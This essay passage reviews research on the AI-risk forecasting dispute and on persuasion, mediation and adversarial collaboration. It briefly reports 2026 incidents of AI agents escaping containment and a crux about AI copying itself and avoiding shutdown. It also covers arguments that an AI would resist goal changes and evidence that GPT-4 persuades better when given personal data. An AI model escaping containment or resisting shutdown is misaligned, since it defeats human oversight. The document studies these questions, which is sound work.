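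The comparison also matters because skeptics have much less uncertainty to remove. For someone at 0.1%, even the perfect question is worth only 0.0034. The researchers chose logarithms partly because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the KL formula alone gives the second move almost nine times as much weight as the first. The second move gets less weight only after each move is divided by the most that person could learn.

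Counting only each participant's best question, the median value was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. A crux with a 20% chance of happening would be worth about the skeptics' median to a skeptic whose estimate is 1% if it would raise that estimate to 3.37% by happening and lower it to 0.41% by not happening.

### What each camp wanted to know

The best question varied from person to person, so a group's best questions were worth less than each person's own best question. The table shows the median share of the maximum for some of the strongest questions resolving by 2030.

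| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Will two of the US, China, the EU and Russia be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
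| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Each camp would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. This can be reasonable. If a superforecaster's peers all became much more worried by 2030, they would probably have seen something alarming, and the superforecaster would expect to find it alarming too. One skeptic said the alignment researchers seemed to think so differently that a change in their views wouldn't be a good reason to change one's own.

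The other preferences also follow from the camps' arguments. Many skeptics doubted that anything could kill every human in a short time, so progress in lethal technology would matter to them. Concerned participants were more likely to think that an advanced AI could do it, and were mainly unsure whether people could align it. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but it would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged.

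Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from this trust in their own peers, the camps' top cruxes didn't overlap. This conclusion depends partly on how the cruxes are ranked. The question about AI avoiding shutdown comes eighth for skeptics by median VOI but second by its median share of the maximum. Each group also had only 11 people, and when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants, the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise.

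Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year through 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before release. The camps disagreed sharply about another of the six, whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems showing instrumental convergence. The median concerned participant thought this 65% likely and the median skeptic 14%, but neither would have changed their estimate of the risk in response to the answer. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce, and another wondered who would decide what counted.

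A question about mathematics was also worth little as a crux. It asked whether AI would solve at least one of several famous problems, such as the Collatz conjecture or a Millennium Prize problem, by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no. The median skeptic put it at 0.12% if yes and 0.10% if no.

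### The best shared crux

The value of information can't show whether an answer would bring two people together. For that the researchers used the value of discrimination (VOD). If two people put the risk at a and b, their disagreement is

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This measures how much each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. VOD is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the answer:

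VOD = D(now) − [w × D(after yes) + (1 − w) × D(after no)]

To get the weight w, the researchers converted the two people's probabilities of a yes into odds, took the geometric mean, and converted the result back into a probability. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, meaning the two people should disagree less on average once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative.

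The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best convergent crux. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, who were the median pair when all 121 were ranked by the share of disagreement the answer should remove.

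| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22.17%, so their expected disagreement afterward is

0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466

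This is 5.35% less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the best shared crux would narrow the gap by only about one point.

This is because neither person can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. If Yael is right that a yes is 31.5% likely, Yael's forecast will still average 22.9% afterward, and the expected gap will hardly change, since Blake's forecast barely moves with either answer. Blake thinks a yes is only 15% likely and therefore expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21.1% on average. Almost all the expected convergence thus comes from their disagreement about whether evaluators will find these abilities.

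The same question was a much better crux for two other participants. Riley, who was concerned, gave a yes a 55% chance, while the skeptic Flint gave it 1%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement, mainly because Riley would become much less concerned if the answer were no, as Flint predicted.

Rosenberg and colleagues also give an imaginary example of an almost perfect crux. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% otherwise. They disagree only because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether the growth happened should eliminate more than 99% of their disagreement. The real participants rarely had disagreements like this, since the skeptics' estimates of the probability of catastrophe stayed low even after alarming news.

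Resolving the crux about METR also wouldn't bring the two sides to a compromise between their forecasts. Most likely, evaluators would find no such abilities and the concerned camp would become a little less worried. If evaluators did find them, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to only 1%. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others thought it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the danger in time.

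The researchers also used the concerned group's probabilities of a yes to calculate how much that group expected skeptics to learn from each question. For the METR question, the median was about 120 times what the skeptics themselves expected to learn, so the two camps could have bet on how surprised the skeptics would be.

### Questions that would push the camps apart

The most divergent question was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would have lowered their forecast from 30% to 15% if it happened. The skeptic Claire, who put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, gave it a 1% chance and didn't care about the answer. A compromise between their probabilities is about 5%, so the most likely answer is no, which would raise Riley's forecast to 33.8%. Their disagreement should grow by about 10%.

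Policy had a similar effect. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed 12 ideas for American AI policy, and participants estimated the chance that the government would be carrying out at least four of them by 2030. The median estimate was 65% in the concerned group and 15% among the skeptics. Everyone in the concerned group would have been less worried if this happened, so the group will end up more worried if it doesn't, as the skeptics expect.

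Finding a divergent crux is still useful because both sides learn that an event they might have expected to settle the argument could make it worse. They also learn whether they disagree about the event or about what it means. How the institute combines the two probabilities also matters here, since Riley's own expected forecast stays at 30%.

### Where the best shared crux stands in late 2026

The METR question runs until the end of 2030, but a yes looks more likely now than in 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped containment don't meet the criteria by themselves. An evaluator has to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, obtain what they need and avoid being shut down, either in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. Hacking a company doesn't show that a model can do all three.

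People can respond to new evidence before the question resolves. If Blake and Yael both came to think a yes was 60% likely and changed nothing else, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to about 26% and Blake's would stay near 0.2%. The best convergent crux would then have widened the gap by about three points. Its score was positive because a no was expected to be more likely, so the camps could move further apart even if they had chosen the question well.

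A yes might also start another argument about what it means. One skeptic, James, pointed out in 2023 that the three abilities might exist only in a very weak form, that the question doesn't require AI to harm anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Concerned participants might answer that better safeguards would come too late.

### Different expectations about the next thousand years

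The camps' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about more kinds of harm from AI over a longer period. The harms included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below four on a ten-point scale. The table shows the median forecasts, which don't add up exactly because each median can come from a different person.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
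|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At least one such outcome by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked the skeptics' long-run worry as its main idea of the week, which corrects the impression that skeptics think AI is harmless. Even before 2100, the skeptics put the chance of this wider group of harms at 7.6%, about 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They also gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI by 2100 in ways that sharply reduced well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

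But the two groups disagree widely about timing, even though their totals are similar. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never". Someone who expects the danger in the 2040s has much more reason to want action now than someone who expects it centuries later. The totals also combine extinction with outcomes that humanity could survive, and no track record shows that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

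Both camps expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay before AI took control. A few important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, which would leave AI with little power over the physical world. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop AI this capable by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

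The two groups differed most on the chance that AI's own actions would cause extinction before 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would cause extinction intentionally, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. For extinction through people's misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. This pattern fits the groups' arguments about AI's goals. The concerned participants thought many different goals would give a powerful AI reason to remove humans. Skeptics replied that such goals are only a small part of the goals an AI might have, and that violence and deception have serious drawbacks as ways to get anything.

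These results support the third explanation, that the camps expect different things in the longer run. They don't show why their expectations differ, because the expectation that AI will take control in 2045 is itself a large part of what the other camp disputes.

### Disagreements about evidence

Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent.

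Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, and one compared the warnings about AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. They also thought forecasts based only on technology ignored how strongly people would react to a threat. Concerned participants replied that past rates of change are a poor guide when the technology could be unlike anything before it. Each side knew its own way of reasoning sometimes fails.

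Readers of the institute's forum summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that concerned participants might trust long chains of reasoning only about AI, and so could be making a special exception for a belief they were attached to. Another suggested that they had to rely on such reasoning, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before.

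A third reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned camp, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. The same reader thought the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was a very bad sign for the argument. But the institute picked these superforecasters for their low estimates, so their reaction can't represent that of superforecasters in general, and the failure is a weaker warning than it first appears.

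The evidence for this fourth explanation comes mainly from participants' comments and from how much more each camp trusted its own peers. Nobody measured how the same people reason about other subjects. The researchers list personality as another possibility, after noticing that skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question. "Worldview" may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

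### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the result affects how much people should expect rational debate to change views on AI. Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, though many of the changes were small, so the result does not show that rational debate fails. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about a third of scholars likewise reported that beliefs had changed in their joint projects. Participants in the AI study also received little new evidence from one another, and a reasonable person who has already heard an argument has no reason to change their view again when it is repeated. A comparison group that spent eight weeks reading the news without talking to the other camp would have helped to show what effect the discussions had.

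The questions were imperfect, and some forecasts were unstable enough to be a weak basis for ranking cruxes. One question asked whether AI would cause two increasingly severe disasters by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After an hour on a version with nearly the same wording, the median was 17%, below where the group had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

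Still, better wording alone probably wouldn't close the gap. No answer to any one of the 37 questions would bring the two median estimates within a factor of ten of each other. The researchers suggest that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. Their own hypothetical example of explosive growth shows that this isn't always true, but it may be true of these participants, whose disagreement seems to have many parts.

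The researchers didn't ask about combinations of events, which might matter much more than any single event. If three independent discoveries each multiplied the median skeptic's odds of catastrophe by ten, that skeptic would go from 0.1% to about 50%. Real discoveries about AI would overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller. Even so, the 5% figure may not be an upper limit on what events by 2030 could do.

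The institute has looked for better questions in a separate project. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters that produced 75 questions, which the researchers then rated by value of information. The "trees" are simplified networks of linked forecasting questions. These links could help with the problem of combinations, because people must consider how one event would affect the chance of another.

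The choice of participants may be the most underrated explanation. Selecting people below 1% and people expected to be above 10% produced a large gap and also affected how likely it was to close. Every skeptic came from the 2022 tournament, where experts could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Anyone persuaded there to go above 1% no longer qualified as a skeptic. The institute then spent two months looking for what would change the minds of those who remained.

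## Experiments and participant surveys on other subjects

Experiments on other subjects avoid some of the 2023 project's selection problems, because researchers can randomly assign people to versions of a conversation that differ in a single feature. Most participants discussed politics with strangers for an hour or so and had no reputation to protect. The results can show that a feature has an effect, but not how large the effect would be for people who argue about AI for a living.

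### Defending a position

A speaker in a stage debate has to defend one side until the end, and even ten minutes of this may affect what a person believes. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online about 30 American social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition on a five-point scale, then learned which side they had been randomly assigned to argue. They had four minutes to open, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude. Some debated another participant and others debated GPT-4.

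In three of the four versions of the experiment, people tended to end up closer to the side they had argued than to their opponent's. Salvi and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that opinions harden when people express them. But many people in this experiment were defending a side they hadn't chosen, and someone who was randomly assigned to argue for uniforms may have liked them a little more afterward. Everyone debated, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much ratings would have changed without a debate.

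*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on issues such as postal voting. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among those who talked to the chatbot, people defending their own view moved further toward the other side than those arguing against it, and warmed more toward people who disagreed with them. Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected people who argued against their own view to soften most, as students had in earlier classroom studies.

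The likely explanation is that the effect depends on who supplies the new arguments. People defending their own view hear the chatbot's case for the other side, while people arguing against their own view hear it defend what they already believe, which may undo the effect of the arguments they come up with themselves. The essay results fit this explanation, since people defending their own view moved further with a chatbot than when they wrote alone, but people arguing against their own view did not.

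Defending a position therefore doesn't have to stop a person from learning, at least when the opponent has something new to offer and nobody is watching. People who defended their own view softened it about equally whether the chatbot debated them or discussed the issue collaboratively. A collaborative tone helped only those who argued against their own view. That group also scored slightly higher two weeks later on a general measure of seeing things from other people's perspectives, but Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

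Neither experiment had an audience, and an audience gives a speaker another reason not to back down. Public commitment can also make it easier for people to change their minds, if they commit to how they will respond to evidence instead of to a position. One scholar quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* advised opponents to record their "conditional beliefs" before a joint study, meaning what they would conclude from each possible result. Paul Christiano did this when he published how far an AI winning gold at the Math Olympiad would raise his forecasts, so ignoring the medal would have been more embarrassing than changing his mind.

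### Anonymous written rounds

The Delphi method goes furthest in removing the audience. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect expert judgments. A coordinator sends each panelist the same questions, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments without names, often with the median and the spread. Panelists answer again, and those far from the rest may have to explain why. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the rounds reach a planned limit.

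Anonymity should let panelists judge an argument without knowing whether a Turing Award winner or a graduate student wrote it, and revise an estimate without others seeing them back down. But it also keeps them from clearing up misunderstandings quickly, as participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament found.

Reading other people's views in private may also do little by itself. In one part of a larger experiment in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put 372 people into 75 small groups. Members wrote down their opinions on public policy and then rated one another's, but agreement within the groups didn't change. This was a much thinner exchange than a full Delphi study, which adds a summary and several chances to revise.

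Delphi's purpose is to produce a good estimate, so a lack of convergence wouldn't count against it. The method can also produce too much agreement. A panelist who sees only the group's median may move toward it without learning a reason to, like the skeptic in 2023 who doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. A coordinator who wants argumentative progress should therefore circulate the arguments and ask panelists to explain their revisions.

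### A neutral mediator

Deliberative polling brings a random sample of the public together in person to discuss an issue, both in small groups with trained, neutral moderators and in larger sessions. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions. In *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues count more than 100 such polls in 28 countries.

The best-known experiment, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters from 47 states together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compare the participants with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions without taking part. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 policy proposals. By the end of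 the weekend they had moved closer on 22 of them, and 19 of these changes were statistically significant.

The changes of opinion may not have lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how people intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). But a teaching guide from PolicyEd (2022) includes a question about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". The guide also reports that participants became more likely to engage in civil society in the long run.

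The control group makes this much stronger evidence than the Munk Debate's vote, but it can't isolate the moderators' effect, because participants also traveled, spent a weekend with strangers and thought about policy for far longer than usual. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, links the changes to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. If that is right, both the arguments and the time with strangers contributed to the changes.

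Tessler and colleagues' 2024 experiment better isolates the effect of mediation. They built a system of language models called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works in four steps with groups of about five people.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
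2. One model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the best drafts and criticize the winner in private, and the system writes new versions that take account of the criticism.

To compare the system with people, the researchers chose a mediator from each of 75 groups and offered them a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their groups had no round of criticism. The result shows that the task is hard for most people, but it doesn't show that AI would beat an experienced negotiator.

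After sessions with the Habermas Machine, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The measure is the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, so in a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so one person switching sides in every fifth group would produce an average gain of eight. Participants reported no change of view in about 60% of rounds and a move toward the group's opinion in 30%.

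Mediation seems to have caused this modest convergence, since people who only read one another's opinions didn't converge at all. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when participants preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, although they hadn't planned that comparison as a main test. Nicholas Carlini played much the same role for the two teams behind *Common Ground*, and the experiment gives some support to the idea that his mediation mattered, not just the teams' willingness to cooperate.

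People moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, although the statements did take minority opinions into account. Minority members made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Even a mediator who treats everyone fairly can lead a group toward whichever view was more common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

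The system also had less success with entrenched disputes. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

In a follow-up discussion, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the system counts rankings because participants could gain influence by exaggerating if it added up how strongly they felt. They also acknowledge that such systems are hard to inspect, so participants may not know whether a statement represents them faithfully.

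Critics object to the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to steer deliberation toward consensus. It also draws on several critiques to argue that approval of a statement isn't enough, and that participants need to be able to trace and contest how it represents their contributions. This applies to disputes over AI risk too, since both camps could approve a bland statement that "AI may pose serious risks" without understanding each other any better.

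A mediator can also have goals other than agreement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes an experiment in which some participants in divisive political chats had an AI assistant that suggested other ways to phrase their messages. They could accept a suggestion, edit their message or ignore the advice. The conversations improved, and participants became more willing to understand opposing views and let others express them, without changing their own positions on policy. This would be a failure by the usual measure of convergence, but such an assistant could help people pass the first test of progress, restating an opponent's view to their satisfaction.

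### Replies tailored to one person

Face-to-face conversation and long dialogue let people respond to their particular opponent instead of a typical one. AI makes this easier to study because a model can follow the same instructions with hundreds of people while tailoring its replies to each. Salvi and colleagues gave some debaters their opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterward, compared with a debate between two people without this information.

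| Opponent | Had personal information | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal information clearly did better than an ordinary human opponent. Excluding ties, it was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to one). Human opponents with the same information did not measurably benefit from it. On the ten questions people felt most strongly about, the tailored GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

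A search for cruxes requires tailoring arguments to a person's reasons for a belief rather than to traits such as age or political party. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They asked 955 people to explain either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then used facts and evidence to argue against that belief in a two-round conversation with each person.

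Average confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by five. Half of the participants thought they were talking to an AI, and the rest had been told that their partner was an "expert". The difference in framing had no significant effect. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and only 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the evidence caused the drop in confidence, and that a human who could assemble the same facts as quickly and present them as calmly should succeed equally well.

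This is encouraging for human debate, although few people could meet that condition. All the participants had a conversation designed to change their belief and rated that belief again immediately afterward, so the study can't show how much of the drop would have happened anyway or how long it lasted. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did find a lasting effect on conspiracy beliefs.

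Both 2025 experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up closer to the truth. In the debates, GPT-4 argued a randomly assigned side, so its success doesn't show which side was right. In the conspiracy study, the researchers chose beliefs that experts already rejected, so persuading people also made their views more accurate. Researchers couldn't identify the mistaken side this way for AI risk, because experts disagree about it.

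Two other studies did measure accuracy. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about future events and discussed them with an AI model that either supported or criticized their reasoning. When the first prediction was wrong, people did better after talking to the critical model. Talking to a model could make an already accurate prediction worse. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't yet know whether their predictions are accurate, so they can't tell whether a critic would help them.

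*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The human judges, who included people with mainstream beliefs and skeptics, judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting a single adviser. This is a point in favor of debate, at least for an audience that wants to know whether a factual claim is true, and a reason to prefer the Munk Debate's two teams to the single advocate at Harvard.

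### Designing the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together before either knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder, but he had only modest hopes that it would persuade opponents, and his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* has the motto "People don't change their minds."

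*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, by Isch, Tetlock and Clark, gives the best evidence on how such projects affect their participants. The researchers contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects answered. In this small sample, about 10 people (34%) reported that beliefs had shifted, 7 (24%) reported no shift, and 12 (41%) gave more complicated answers.

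The question behind the 34% asked whether either side had changed its view, so some of the ten may have been reporting a change in their opponent. Five scholars thought their opponent hadn't changed their view enough, and nobody thought the results had favored the opponent more than themselves. These answers can't all be right if opponents from the same project gave them. They suggest that people who agree on a test may still disagree about which side its results favor.

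The sample probably also makes the method look better than it is. All the respondents came from projects that had led to a publication or were about to, and nobody replied from an abandoned project. Scholars who had a miserable time may also have been less willing to respond. Those who did respond were very positive about the experience. Most reported little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those only under particular circumstances.

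The participants' most common advice was to choose opponents carefully and involve a neutral arbiter. Three arbiters who answered the survey did much more than a debate moderator who keeps time. They paused meetings when people became angry, reminded busy scholars of deadlines, and sometimes negotiated with each side in separate emails. One analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

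A study of political rigidity shows how opponents can settle what a claim means by designing a study together. Researchers had long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together a proponent of each view. The collaborators listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

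The collaborators then tested 6,181 Americans and found very small differences. Conservatives updated slightly less than liberals, and people with extreme views usually updated slightly less than moderates. The collaborators had chosen not to agree in advance how large a difference would matter, because they wanted to interpret the results together. They concluded that the evidence didn't justify broad claims of a strong link. In a more hostile dispute, every side could have used the lack of an agreed threshold to claim success.

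AI can now do some of the preparation for an adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the literature, organized the main disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, in which people did overestimate more in that situation.

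Both camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the convergence can't be attributed to the models. The models may have helped most by giving both sides a map of the dispute that neither had produced. The two AI risk camps could use the same kind of map, though they might disagree about whose model should produce it.

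### How far the results carry over to AI risk

The experiments on defending a position probably understate the problem for public experts. If ten minutes of arguing for an assigned side can affect a participant's opinion, ten years of defending a view in interviews and books may affect an expert's much more. A well-known researcher who publicly backs down also risks press coverage. The openness that Zhu and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to such experts, because the arguments may have been new to the study's participants, whereas LeCun and Bengio have been hearing each other's for years.

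Anonymous rounds would make it easier to back down, but anonymity is hard to achieve in a small field where people recognize one another's favorite arguments. It also stops the public from checking a famous forecaster's record. Pseudonyms are a compromise, since they let readers match each person's reasons to their numbers without publicly identifying anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues used pseudonyms such as "Blake" and "Yael" when they published participants' forecasts.

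Mediation carries over better, because a mediator can help people state a disagreement without knowing who is right. Its most likely benefit is an accurate joint text. The eight-point gain in agreement is a poor guide to how forecasts of catastrophe would change, since experts' views on AI risk are probably more like British views on Brexit than on prisons. An AI mediator might also put people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. Such skeptics may well belong to the concerned camp, whose members have their own reasons to distrust an AI company's model as a mediator.

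Tailored replies should help experts too, provided they address each expert's actual reasons, as the one-to-one calls in the 2023 project did. But a model with access to every argument could be equally good at raising a skeptic's estimate toward 20% or lowering a worried researcher's toward 0.1%, and no one could check which estimate was right. Using such a model to find the weakest step in each side's case would be safer than judging it by how many people it persuades.

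Jointly designed tests lose the most when applied to AI risk. Psychologists can run their experiment within months and look at the result together, while the main question about AI may stay open until 2100. Opponents then have to test something that resolves sooner, and the test they agree on may not address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that tests on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral claims. The 2023 project's question about published examples of instrumental convergence had this problem, since the camps disagreed about it but the answer wouldn't have changed either camp's median forecast of catastrophe.

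In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) propose a way for opponents to test a theory through argument when experiments can't readily settle the dispute. A critic and an advocate of the theory first agree on its weak points and on what would count as an answer. The critic then builds the strongest version of the theory and practices defending it, under the advocate's supervision. After that, the critic develops objections, and the advocate checks them for misunderstandings and tries to answer them using arguments already in print. They repeat these last two steps until the advocate admits that the theory needs revising, or the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has saved it.

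In the coffee robot debate, this would have required LeCun to explain instrumental convergence to Stuart Russell's satisfaction before rejecting it. He would probably have had to address a point nobody raised in 2019, that such a robot would also resist changes to its goal. Russell would have had to either show that the argument still works when designers add penalties and safeguards, or revise it. Neither would have needed to wait for a dangerous machine or give up his overall view.

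The procedure has had little testing. McQueen and Müller developed it during two projects in which each criticized a theory the other had worked on, one about consciousness and quantum physics and one about the nature of reality. In the first, which had a neutral mediator, they found that McQueen's theory needed surprisingly many extra terms to work as intended. The two projects took several years, and both men wanted them to succeed.
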